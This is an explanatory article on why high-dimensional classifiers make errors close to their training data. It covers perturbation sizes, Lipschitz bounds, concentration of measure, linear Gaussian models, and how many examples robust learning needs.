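# Errors close to the training data in high-dimensional learned models

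## Small perturbations, distances and error rates in high dimensions

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Machine learning produces classifiers by adjusting a model's parameters until its answers match the labels on a set of training examples. Engineers usually judge the model by its accuracy on examples not used in training. High accuracy on that test does not show how wrong the model can be on inputs very close to an example it gets right.

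A small change to an image can make a neural network's answer completely wrong, as researchers have known since they found the first adversarial images in 2013. *Can We Rely on AI?* (Higham, 2023) gives a typical case. SqueezeNet, an 18-layer image network trained on more than a million photographs, correctly labelled a picture of a golden retriever. Higham then computed a change too slight for the eye to notice, and the network labelled the altered picture a cabbage butterfly.

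The number of coordinates in an input, d, matters a great deal. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, stores each picture as 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so d = 3,072. If every value runs from 0 to 1, each picture is a point in a 3,072-dimensional cube. But Higham points out that natural images may lie on a surface of much lower dimension inside the cube, in which case limits that depend on a large d may not apply.

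### Four ways to differ from the training examples

A new input can be a fresh draw from the distribution that produced the training examples, a known example plus random noise whose direction is independent of the model, or a known example plus an adversarial perturbation, which is a change of limited size chosen to make the model err. It can also come from a different distribution, as when a hospital replaces its scanner. Work on errors near the training data concerns the first three kinds of input, and a separate literature covers changes of distribution.

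Random noise and adversarial perturbations are both small changes to a familiar input, but their effects differ greatly. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) reports experiments on networks that included some trained on CIFAR-10 images with random noise from a ball of radius 16. Adversarial perturbations with a mean length of around 0.1 still changed these networks' answers on the test images where the attack worked. The noise was almost always much longer than that. By a theorem in *Lecture notes on high-dimensional data* (2021), at least 1 − exp(−εd) of the volume of a d-dimensional unit ball lies within ε of its surface, so with 3,072 coordinates practically every draw from the ball of radius 16 has a length above 15.8.

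An image can have many directions in which a small change causes an error. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, took 100 CIFAR-10 test images that their networks classified correctly. For each image they searched for the shortest change that altered the network's classification, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on through 50 directions. The required distance grew slowly and smoothly, and for an ordinarily trained network the changes were still hard to see at the fiftieth direction. Random noise usually has only a small component in these directions. On average, 50/3,072 of the squared length of a random step in 3,072 dimensions lies in any given 50-dimensional subspace, so the component in that subspace is about 13% of the step's length.

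### Error rates and distances to error

Write c(x) for the true label of an input x and h(x) for the model's label. The error set E contains every input that the model misclassifies, whether or not such an input is ever likely to turn up:

E = {x : h(x) ≠ c(x)}

The test error is the probability that a fresh input lands in this set:

μ(E) = P[x ∈ E]

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, set a second quantity beside it, the mean distance from a fresh input to the nearest error:

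d(E) = mean over x of dist(x, E)

(The d in d(E) stands for distance and has nothing to do with the number of coordinates.) Robust error at size ε is the probability that a fresh input has an error within reach:

R(ε) = P[some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε lies in E]

Robust error equals the test error at ε = 0 and can only rise as ε grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) explains that the rise can be steep because the model must give the right label to every input in a ball around x, and many of those inputs are not natural.

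The mean distance d(E) equals the area between the robust error curve R(ε) and the line at 1, and Markov's inequality gives R(ε) ≥ 1 − d(E)/ε. If the mean distance is 0.1, at least half of all fresh inputs have an error within 0.2. In the experiments of Gilmer and colleagues, the distances clustered tightly around their mean, so d(E) was close to the largest perturbation that a model could withstand on most inputs.

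Adversarial examples are puzzling because μ(E) and d(E) can both be tiny. A page ruled with fine, closely spaced lines shows how this is possible, since it is nearly all white but every white point is close to ink. On a flat page the ink has to be spread out like this, because a single blot of the same area would leave most of the page far from it. In high dimensions even a single blot can be close to most points, because of geometry rather than anything specific to neural networks.

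### Three definitions of an adversarial example

The definition of E compares the model's label on an input with the true label of that same input, but much of the literature uses other comparisons. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in use into three types, according to what the model's label on the perturbed input, h(x′), must differ from.

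| Definition | Condition | Can a perfect classifier have such examples? |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | Yes |
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | No |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x) | Yes |

All three definitions agree if the model is right on the original input and the perturbation doesn't change the true label. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) note in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that both conditions nearly always hold for accurate models and small perturbations. In those cases the choice of definition hardly matters. It matters most for a perfect classifier, which has no error set and therefore has infinite error-region robustness. Its prediction still changes at the true boundary between two classes, so an input just beside that boundary counts as vulnerable under the other two definitions.

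Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition because it guarantees that the model makes a mistake. They give an example of a model that is very robust under the prediction-change definition but fragile under the error-region one. Inputs are random strings of bits, and the true label is "yes" when every bit on a certain list equals 1. Suppose the true list has 5 bits and the model has learned a list of 100 that includes them. Changing the model's prediction takes 50 flips on average, since about half of its 100 bits start at 0. Producing a mistake never takes more than 6 flips, because setting the 5 bits on the true list to 1 makes the true label "yes" while the model almost always still answers "no".

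The error-region condition is usually impossible to measure for photographs, because nobody has labelled the perturbed image. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) uses this point to argue for the corrupted-instance version. Image experiments therefore generally compare the model's answer with the original image's label. The error-region condition can be measured on artificial problems, where a formula gives the true label of every point.

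### The size of a perturbation

Two measures of size dominate. The L2 size of a perturbation δ is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. The L-infinity size is the largest change to any one coordinate. They bracket each other:

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞

A perturbation reaches the upper limit when it changes every coordinate by the same amount. Experiments on CIFAR-10 commonly allow an L-infinity size of 8/255, which is eight steps on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale. A change of that size in all 3,072 coordinates has L2 length √3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74. That is about 3% of the pixel cube's diagonal, √3,072 ≈ 55.4, which is the longest possible distance between two images.

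The same L2 limit of 1.74 would also allow a change of 0.87 in each of just four coordinates, which the L-infinity limit forbids. The L2 length of a fixed change per coordinate also depends on the dimension d. On a 224 × 224 colour image, which has 150,528 coordinates, a change of 8/255 everywhere has length 12.2, so an L2 figure means little without the dimension. Neither measure tracks what people see. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which uses both, states that no distance metric is a perfect measure of perceptual similarity. Shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel can produce a large change by both measures, though hardly anyone would notice.

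The distance between classes is a better standard for calling a perturbation small. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that the closest pair of CIFAR-10 training images with different labels is 0.212 apart in L-infinity distance, nearly seven times the usual perturbation. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) found in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* that 95% of CIFAR-10 images have an L2 distance of at least 4.58 to the nearest image of another class. Even half that distance, 2.29, is more than the 1.74 that the usual perturbation can reach in L2.

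Images of different classes are therefore far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist, as a short proof by Yang and colleagues shows. Suppose any two inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart, and label each point by whichever class is nearest. An input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. A perturbation smaller than r changes each of those distances by less than r, so its own class stays the nearest. Building this classifier requires every input that each class can contain, but a learner has only a sample. Huster and colleagues prove a similar result from the sample alone, but add that the function in their proof would probably generalise poorly.

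### The elementary bound

The obvious way to control errors near a training example is to limit how fast the model's output can change. The Lipschitz constant L of a function is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in input that caused it, or loosely its steepest slope. Let f be the model's numerical score, g the target that it should match, and xᵢ a training example. Going from x to xᵢ and back, the triangle inequality gives

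|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(xᵢ)| + |f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)| + |g(xᵢ) − g(x)|

and the two outer terms are each at most a Lipschitz constant times the distance travelled, so

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ |f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)| + (L_f + L_g) · ‖x − xᵢ‖

The error at x is at most the error at the training example plus the distance between them multiplied by the sum of the model's and the target's Lipschitz constants. The bound includes the target's constant because a smooth model will fail near a training example if the target changes quickly there.

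Suppose the target is +1 on one class and −1 on the other, and the model fits the training data exactly. If the model has Lipschitz constant L_f, its sign cannot flip within a distance of 1/L_f of a training example. Guaranteeing no flip within an L2 distance of 1.74 therefore requires L_f below about 0.57. Two training images of opposite classes that are 4.58 apart force L_f to be at least 2/4.58, or about 0.44, which leaves a fairly narrow range of possible values.

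The bound does not help in two common situations. One is when the training example is far away. Two random points on a sphere of radius 1 in high dimension are typically about √2 apart, and when Gilmer and colleagues drew 10,000 random points on such a sphere in 500 dimensions, the closest pair were 1.25 apart. At a distance of 1.25, the bound reaches 1 and no longer determines the sign once the two constants add up to 0.8. The bound can therefore cover a slightly perturbed training example, but hardly ever a fresh draw, so closeness to the training set alone does not explain a model's accuracy on fresh draws in such a space.

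The other is a Lipschitz constant that is large or that nobody can compute accurately. Computing a network's exact constant is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in general. Researchers instead multiply the constants of the separate layers to get an upper bound, or take the steepest slope at sampled inputs to get a lower bound. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, computed both bounds for ResNet50, a widely used image network, and found them about 40 orders of magnitude apart. They think the true constant, at least near the data, is close to the lower bound. In a two-dimensional toy problem, where they could sample a million points, the lower bound was 136, the upper bound 389 and the densely sampled estimate 144. Even a slope of 144 lets a score change by 1 over a distance of 0.007.

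Training can force the ceiling down, but this can reduce accuracy. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, did this for transformers, the type of network behind language models. With a ceiling below 10, a model with 145 million parameters reached 21% accuracy on internet text, against 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. To match the baseline, they had to let the ceiling rise to 10²⁶⁴, which is too high to provide a useful guarantee. A lower ceiling did bring some benefit in small image networks. Of two CIFAR-10 models with equal accuracy of about 45%, the one with a ceiling of 15.2 held up better under attack than the one with a ceiling of 7,618.8.

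A large Lipschitz constant allows errors near typical inputs but doesn't guarantee them. For example, the model with a Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴ had a largest internal activation of only 160 on real text, compared with 148,480 for the baseline. Showing that errors must lie close to typical inputs requires an argument about how much of the space lies near the error set.

### Concentration of measure and isoperimetry

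If we choose any point on a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions as the north pole, a random point on the sphere typically lies about 1/√d above or below the equator. This is because the squares of its d coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, each square averages 1/d. As d grows, nearly the whole surface lies close to the equator.

| Coordinates, d | Share of the sphere at a height between −0.1 and 0.1 |
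|---|---|
| 3 | 10% |
| 10 | 23% |
| 100 | 68% |
| 500 | 97.5% |
| 3,072 | 99.999997% |

Counterintuitively, most of a high-dimensional ball or sphere lies near the equator whichever point is chosen as the pole. *Lecture notes on high-dimensional data* attributes this, for the solid ball, to the ball getting thinner in all of the other d − 1 dimensions at once between the centre and the pole. A lemma in *Concentration of Measure Phenomena for Quantum States on a Higher Dimensional Equator* (2026) shows that the share of the surface above height t/√(d − 2) is at most C exp(−at²), where the constants C and a do not depend on d.

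This crowding also keeps training examples far from newly sampled points. If one training example is taken as the pole, almost every other point on the sphere lies near the equator, about √2 away. In 500 dimensions, less than 10⁻⁸³ of the sphere lies within 0.5 of a given point, so it would take more than 10⁸² training examples for half of the sphere to be that close to at least one of them.

In high dimensions, a set that covers a sizeable share of a sphere's surface is close to most points on the sphere. Consider a polar cap that covers 1% of the unit sphere. In three dimensions, the cap starts at height 0.98, close to the pole, and most points are far from it. It starts at height 0.10 in 500 dimensions and at 0.04 in 3,072 dimensions. Most points on these high-dimensional spheres have heights near 0, so nearly all of them are a short distance from the cap.

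By the isoperimetric inequality on the sphere, among all error sets that cover a given share of the surface, a cap has the smallest share of the sphere within any given distance of it. An error set of any other shape therefore has at least as much of the sphere within that distance. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) concludes that if a set is not too small, almost every point on a high-dimensional sphere is a short distance from it.

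The general name for this property, on spheres and elsewhere, is concentration of measure. It is usually quantified by the concentration function α(ε), the largest probability that can lie more than ε away from a set holding at least half of the total probability. By the table above, α(0.1) is about 1.3% on the sphere in 500 dimensions. Several theorems about unavoidable errors depend on α being small, which has to be checked by measurement for real data. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found real image classes packed into regions far smaller than those theorems typically assume, so the sphere's numbers do not automatically apply to photographs.

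## A linear classifier on two Gaussian classes

A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate of an input by a weight and adds the products to get a score. It outputs +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. Its boundary is flat, and an input's distance from the boundary is the absolute value of its score divided by the Euclidean length of the weight vector. When each class follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the test error and the robust error have exact formulas. Small perturbations can greatly reduce the accuracy of even this classifier, so the depth and complicated shape of neural networks can't be the only cause of such errors.

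### Small changes that add up

Write w for the weights and w·x for the score. An attacker who may change every coordinate by up to ε does the most damage by moving each one by exactly ε, in the direction that its weight makes harmful. The score then moves by

ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, based their explanation on this sum. If the weights have an average absolute size m, the score moves by εmd, which grows in proportion to the number of coordinates although no coordinate changes by more than ε. With enough pixels, the score can therefore change a lot even when each pixel changes by less than the precision at which it is stored, a difference the classifier should ignore. They tested a logistic regression, a linear classifier, that separated handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection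 of 28 × 28 greyscale digits. A shift of 0.25 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

Random noise of the same L2 length changes the score far less. If each coordinate moves by +ε or −ε at random, the length is still ε√d, but most of the contributions to the score cancel and the typical change is only ε‖w‖₂. The attacker's advantage over noise is therefore the ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. This ratio is √d (28 for an MNIST image) when all the weights have the same absolute size, about 0.8√d when they look like Gaussian draws, and 1 when the classifier relies on a single coordinate.

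This cancellation also makes training with noise a poor defence. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a small neural network on digits with ±ε noise in every pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of attacked test images, compared with 89.4% for a network with no defence. Training the same kind of network on worst-case perturbations instead reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

For networks, the attack replaces the weights with the gradient of the loss, on the assumption that a network is close to linear around each input. The attack works well, but the assumption is doubtful. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its attacked version lie in different linear pieces of the network's function, and that the function bends more often along the attack direction than along a random one. The sum above is exact for linear classifiers but at best a rough guide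 for other models.

### Ten thousand weak features

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, studied data with many weak features. In a version with round numbers, an input has 10,000 independent features, each with mean 0.02 in class +1, mean −0.02 in class −1, and a standard deviation of 1. The sign of one feature gives the right class 50.8% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has the same mean of ±0.02 but a standard deviation of only 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Zero is therefore two standard deviations from either mean, so a classifier that uses the sign of the average is right 97.7% of the time.

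Now shift every feature slightly against its class.

| Shift per feature | L2 length of the shift | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 97.7% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 84.1% |
| 0.02 | 2 | 50.0% |
| 0.03 | 3 | 15.9% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 2.3% |

A typical input has length 100, so the last shift is 4% as long. Random changes of ±0.04 have the same length as that shift but move the average by only about 0.0004, so accuracy stays at 97.7%.

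No other rule has a lower test error on these two classes than the averaging rule. It is still vulnerable to small shifts because the class centres are only 4 apart, while two inputs of the same class are typically 141 apart. A shift of 0.04 per feature turns the distribution of one class into exactly that of the other, so nobody could tell a shifted input from an unshifted member of the other class. If the true label of a point is defined as the more probable class at that point, the averaging rule has no error set, but its robust error under the corrupted-instance definition is 97.7%.

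### The tilt of the boundary

Tanay and Griffin (2016) objected in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that high dimension does not explain adversarial examples. The change in score grows with d, but the score itself grows in proportion. They enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplies d by 51, and trained a linear classifier on each version. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Causing 99% of the digits to be misclassified took an L2 perturbation of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

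The example with weak features supports their claim about the ratio, since a shift of 0.02 per feature cancels the average signal whether there are 100 features or a million. The accuracy does change with d, and would be 57.9% with 100 such features. Reaching 97.7% accuracy requires a mean of 0.2 per feature with 100 features, 0.02 with 10,000 and 0.002 with a million. High dimension therefore makes it possible to classify accurately from features so weak that a tiny change reverses them, but it doesn't force a classifier to depend on such features.

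In another of Tanay and Griffin's problems, the images had 100 × 100 pixels, so d was again 10,000. The left half was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignored the left half and weighted the right half evenly. Reaching its boundary requires turning the whole right half mid-grey, a change of length 35, and going further produces a real image of the other class. With weak features the corresponding distance was only 2, even though d was the same, because the classes were closer together.

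Tanay and Griffin's explanation measures the strength of adversarial examples by the angle between a classifier's weights and those of the nearest-centroid classifier. The nearest-centroid classifier assigns an input to the class whose mean is closer, so its boundary is perpendicular to the line between the two means. A boundary can tilt a long way with little effect on accuracy if it tilts along a direction in which the data hardly vary. In their calculation for a Gaussian cloud whose variance in one direction is a millionth of that in another, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the classification of only 0.2% of inputs. If these angles are measured from the nearest-centroid weights, the same tilt brings the boundary about six times closer to the class means.

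On the 10,000 weak features, the averaging rule is the nearest-centroid classifier, so its tilt angle is zero. Reflecting one class across its boundary gives exactly the other class, which meets their strict condition for having no adversarial examples. Tilt therefore can't explain the collapse in the table.

But tilt can bring the boundary much closer to the class means. Suppose we add one more feature, with mean 0 in both classes and a standard deviation of 0.001, and tilt the weights 81° towards it. The accuracy is still 97.7%, because the new feature varies too little to affect the score much, but the distance from a class mean to the boundary drops from 2 to 0.31. Crossing the boundary at its nearest point means moving the new feature by about 300 of its standard deviations, which takes the input well away from those the classifier would normally receive. The same effect occurs in two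 dimensions, since the 10,000 original features enter only through their average.

A tilt towards a useless feature is overfitting, and Tanay and Griffin found that regularisation, a penalty on large weights, controls it. Their trained classifiers approached the nearest-centroid rule when the penalty was strong, but tilted along directions of low variance and became very easy to fool when it was weak. Tanay and Griffin also point out that the successful perturbations on MNIST are visible and look roughly like the difference between an average 3 and an average 7. The perturbations that fool large networks on photographs look like faint noise, so the linear case may be a different phenomenon.

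### Accuracy against robustness

Regularisation doesn't help when the fragile features are useful. In the full model of Tsipras and colleagues, an input has one strong feature and d weak features. The strong feature equals the true label with probability p and its opposite otherwise, and the weak features have mean ±η. With p = 0.95, the strong feature alone gives 95% accuracy, and no perturbation smaller than 1 can flip it. Averaging the weak features gives over 99% accuracy once η is at least 3/√d, but shifting each one by 2η reverses the sign of its mean.

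They proved that any classifier with a test error of at most δ has a robust accuracy of at most

p/(1 − p) · δ

against an attacker who can shift each feature by 2η. At p = 0.95 the bound is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% accuracy keeps at most 19% under attack and one with 96% keeps at most 76%.

Let a be the classifier's error rate on inputs whose strong feature agrees with the label, and b its error rate on the rest. The strong feature agrees with probability p, so the test error is pa + (1 − p)b. Suppose an attacker reverses the weak features and leaves the strong one unchanged. An input from class +1 with a strong feature of +1 then looks exactly like an ordinary input from class −1 whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier labels such inputs +1 at rate b, so b is its accuracy on the attacked inputs. By the same reasoning, its accuracy under attack is a when the strong feature disagrees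 with the label. The robust accuracy is therefore at most pb + (1 − p)a, which can't exceed p/(1 − p) times the test error because p is at least one half.

This trade-off is a property of the distribution, so more data doesn't remove it. Robustness also depends on the training method. Tsipras and colleagues showed that a standard linear method, given the whole distribution, reaches over 99% accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy when η is at least 4/√d. Adversarial training in the same setting learns to use the strong feature, and its standard and robust accuracy are both p.

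No classifier is both very accurate and robust in this Gaussian model. Photographs may not resemble it, because CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are far enough apart for such a classifier to exist at the usual perturbation size. Tsipras and colleagues allow that one may exist, but argue that leading image classifiers may still get part of their accuracy from fragile features. In their experiments, adversarial training improved accuracy on ordinary test images when training data were scarce, most clearly on MNIST, but reduced it when the classifiers had the full training sets.

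For purely Gaussian classes there is an exact account of when the two aims conflict. Let μ be the mean of class +1, with the other class at −μ, and let both classes have covariance matrix Σ. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, uses the following formula, and credits earlier work for closely related ones. Against perturbations of limited L2 length, the weights with the lowest possible robust error are

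w = (Σ + τI)⁻¹ μ

where τ is 0 with no attacker and grows with the permitted length. If the features are independent with variances λᵢ, the weight of feature i is μᵢ/(λᵢ + τ). With τ = 0 a feature that hardly varies can get an enormous weight. As τ grows the weights line up with μ, which is the nearest-centroid direction. Robustness undoes the tilt, in other words. When all the variances are equal there is no tilt to undo, and one classifier is best on both counts.

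The extra feature becomes informative if its mean is ±0.001 and its standard deviation stays at 0.001. The most accurate classifier on this feature and the 10,000 weak ones then weights it 50,000 times as heavily as a weak feature and reaches 98.7% accuracy, one point better than before. Its boundary is 0.005 from the class means instead of 2, which is 400 times closer. If an attacker may add a perturbation of length 1, the formula gives τ ≈ 1, the extra feature's weight drops to a tenth of a weak feature's, and accuracy returns to about 97.7%.

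Kumano also tested transformers that learn a new classification task from labelled examples in the prompt, without changing their parameters. On pairs of classes from Caltech-256, a collection of photographs, switching from ordinary to adversarial pretraining raised accuracy under attack from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered accuracy without an attack from 78.0% to 74.6%.

*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a 2023 result that unequal class sizes can also cause a conflict between accuracy and robustness. Suppose the classifier uses the weak features, and class −1 is nine times as common as class +1. On the line through the two class means, which are at +2 and −2, the most accurate boundary is at 0.55, shifted towards the rarer class. An attacker with a budget of 1 moves the effective means to +1 and −1 and the best boundary to 1.10, so no single threshold is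 best both with and without an attack.

### How many examples a robust classifier needs

Everything so far assumed that the learner knows the distribution. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, asked instead how many examples it takes to find a robust classifier when one exists. In their Gaussian model the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

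x = yθ + σg

where g is standard Gaussian noise and θ is an unknown vector of length √d, so that its coordinates are typically around 1 in size. The noise level is σ = c·d^(1/4) for a small constant c. In high dimension σ is well above 1, and each coordinate is mostly noise. The signal as a whole is strong, though, because each class mean lies d^(1/4)/c standard deviations from the ideal boundary. Anyone who knew θ could classify almost perfectly, even against an attacker who can shift every coordinate by 0.25.

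One training example is enough for a low test error. If the weights are that example multiplied by its label, then w = θ + σg. The score on a fresh input, multiplied by the true label, has mean d and a standard deviation of about σ²√d = c²d, which comes mainly from the inner product of two independent noise vectors. The mean is therefore about 1/c² standard deviations on the correct side of zero, however large d is.

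The same weights are easy to attack because most of their size is noise. Their absolute values sum to about 0.8σd, so an attacker can lower a score that averages d by 0.8εσd. The classifier fails once ε passes roughly 1.25/σ, a threshold that shrinks like d^(−1/4). Averaging n examples reduces the noise in the weights to σ/√n and shrinks the attacker's effect in proportion. The effect falls below d once n exceeds about 0.64ε²σ², which is of order ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues prove that if c is at most 1/32, then 64ε²√d examples are enough for a robust error of 1%, for ε from d^(−1/4)/4 up to 1/4.

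The gap is visible at moderate dimension. The Gaussian formulas for the averaged weights give the following results for d = 10,000, ε = 0.25 and σ² = 43, the noise variance at which one training example gives a test error of about 1%.

| Training examples | Test error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 77% |
| 2 | 0.07% | 43% |
| 4 | under 0.001% | 8% |
| 7 | under 0.001% | 0.4% |

Schmidt and colleagues proved that for large d no method can do much better than averaging. If θ is itself drawn from a Gaussian, any learner with fewer than a constant times ε²√d/log d examples has an expected robust error of almost one half, about the same as a classifier that always predicts the same class.

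In the proof, the best available description of the next input from class +1 after n examples is a Gaussian distribution with some mean m, and for class −1 it is the same distribution with mean −m. With few examples, the learner knows little about θ, and every coordinate of m is small. If none of them exceeds ε, the attacker can subtract m from inputs of class +1 and add it to inputs of class −1. Both classes then have the same distribution, centered at zero, and any rule is wrong half the time on average. The largest coordinate of m is around √(n/(σ² + n)) · √(2 log d), and requiring this to stay below ε gives the bound, including its logarithm. The attacker's shift depends on the data and not on the classifier, so the same perturbation works against every learning method.

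With ε = 0.25 and the noise level in the table (σ² = 0.43√d), this lower bound rules out a robust error below one quarter from a single example only when d reaches roughly 800,000. At d = 10,000, averaging fails with one example, but the theorem does not rule out success by another method.

In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues applied the idea to images. They trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10, and it resisted attack on nearly all of its training images but on only 47% of test images, although its ordinary test accuracy was about 87%. They suggested that the training set might be too small for robustness. They were cautious about linking this result to the theorem, because real images may have less noise than the Gaussian model assumes, and a network's architecture can carry prior knowledge that makes up for missing examples.

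### Features with only two values

A second model from Schmidt and colleagues shows that the need for extra examples depends on the shape of the noise. In this model, every coordinate is +1 or −1 and agrees with the class pattern with probability 1/2 + τ, where τ measures the strength of the signal and is of order d^(−1/4). One example again gives a classifier with a test error of 1%.

Linear classifiers have the same problem as before. None is robust once ε exceeds 3τ, and below that level learning a robust one takes on the order of ε²d examples, up to logarithmic factors, or about √d when ε is close to τ. But a classifier can first round each coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1. A perturbation smaller than 1 cannot change a coordinate's sign, so rounding restores the original input exactly, and a single example gives a robust error of 1% for every ε below 1.

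Two distributions that are equally easy to learn in the ordinary sense can differ by a factor of √d in how much data robust learning requires, and one simple non-linear step can account for the difference. On MNIST, where nearly all pixels are black or white, adding a thresholding layer sharply reduced the number of training images needed for robust accuracy. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many values. A result about Gaussian noise and L-infinity perturbations therefore doesn't necessarily apply to other data.

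### Examples without labels

The missing examples don't need labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, returned to the Gaussian model and used self-training, in three steps:

1. Average the few labelled examples to get an accurate but fragile classifier.
2. Use it to guess labels for a large set of unlabelled inputs.
3. Average those inputs, each multiplied by its guessed label, to get the final weights.

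The guesses can be poor as long as most are correct. Correct guesses add θ to the sum and wrong ones subtract it, so a correct majority leaves a positive multiple of θ in the final weights. As the unlabelled set grows, the noise averages out and the direction of the weights approaches θ. If n₀ labelled examples are enough for a useful test error, then n₀ labels plus 288ε²√(d/n₀) · n₀ unlabelled inputs give a robust error of 0.1%. With labelled examples only, the corresponding constant is 4 instead of 288, so the proof uses 72 times as many inputs to make up for the missing labels. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) and *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) reported similar results at the same time.

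In practice, unlabelled data include inputs irrelevant to the task. Carmon and colleagues show that self-training still works when only a fraction of the inputs are relevant, but the number of relevant inputs it needs is inversely proportional to that fraction. If half the inputs are relevant, self-training needs twice as many relevant inputs, and so four times as many inputs in total, as it would if all were relevant.

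They then added 500,000 unlabelled images to the 50,000 labelled ones in CIFAR-10. Accuracy under attacks of size 8/255 rose to 62.5%, against 55.4% for the robust training method they built on, and ordinary accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. (Later models, many trained on generated images, have well exceeded these figures.) Self-training on the extra images without the robust loss gave 0% accuracy under attack. On a dataset of house numbers, restoring the true labels of the extra images added at most one percentage point. That fits the theory well, since the shortage was of inputs rather than labels.

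### When more data widens the gap

More training data doesn't always narrow the performance gap between robust and standard models on ordinary inputs. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) compared the two on two Gaussian classes. The loss is minus the score for the correct class, and the size of each weight is capped. Standard training then gives every feature the largest allowed weight, with the same sign as that feature's average in the training data. Robust training does the same for features whose average exceeds ε in absolute value, and gives the others a weight of zero.

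With few examples, the measured average of a feature with true mean μ₀ is so noisy that it usually falls outside the range from −ε to ε, and both methods give the feature the same weight. As more data reduce the noise, the average falls inside that range more often and robust training drops the feature, so the gap grows. If μ₀ is larger than ε, the average eventually stays outside the range and the gap closes. If μ₀ is smaller than ε, the average eventually stays inside the range, so robust training keeps dropping the feature and the gap keeps growing towards a fixed limit.

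For the weak features above, with mean 0.02 and standard deviation 1, the theorem of Chen and colleagues implies that the gap grows until at least 3,750 examples when ε = 0.01, and until about 15,000 when ε = 0.019. At ε = 0.04 it never stops growing. However, this gap is in loss, which keeps falling as the score for the correct class rises, even when the answer is already right. Dropping a feature therefore always increases a model's loss, though its error rate may hardly change. The theorem does not show that robust models make more and more extra mistakes as data accumulate.

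### Costs for particular distributions and for all of them

Kumano recently proved that in-context prediction on Gaussian classes needs one example to come within a fixed margin of the best possible error on ordinary inputs, and on the order of √d examples to come within the same margin on inputs attacked with perturbations of limited L2 length. This result closes the logarithmic gap between the upper and lower bounds.

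Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that robustness requires no extra examples. They require a guarantee that holds for every distribution, so the number of examples needed depends on the VC dimension of a set of classifiers, the largest number of points that the set can label in every possible way. If some classifier in the set makes no errors even under attack, a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension divided by the target error is enough, as in ordinary learning. Their method trains robust classifiers on many random halves of the data and takes a majority vote, so the resulting classifier may not belong to the original set.

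The results are compatible because they have different baselines. Linear classifiers in d dimensions have a VC dimension of about d, so a guarantee for every distribution takes on the order of d examples per unit of error, with or without an attacker. The Gaussian model is a very favourable case, where ordinary learning needs one example and robust learning needs about √d, both far below d. Schmidt and colleagues had left open whether on the order of d examples are enough to learn a linear boundary when an attacker perturbs the test inputs. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that they are, provided that the learner may return a vote.

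Schmidt and colleagues also asked whether the gap can be wider than √d. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) shows that it can, by constructing settings in which robust learning takes a number of examples exponential in d. It also proves that exponentially many examples are always enough when the inputs lie in a bounded box and a classifier robust to L-infinity perturbations exists, because the label of the nearest training example is then nearly always right.

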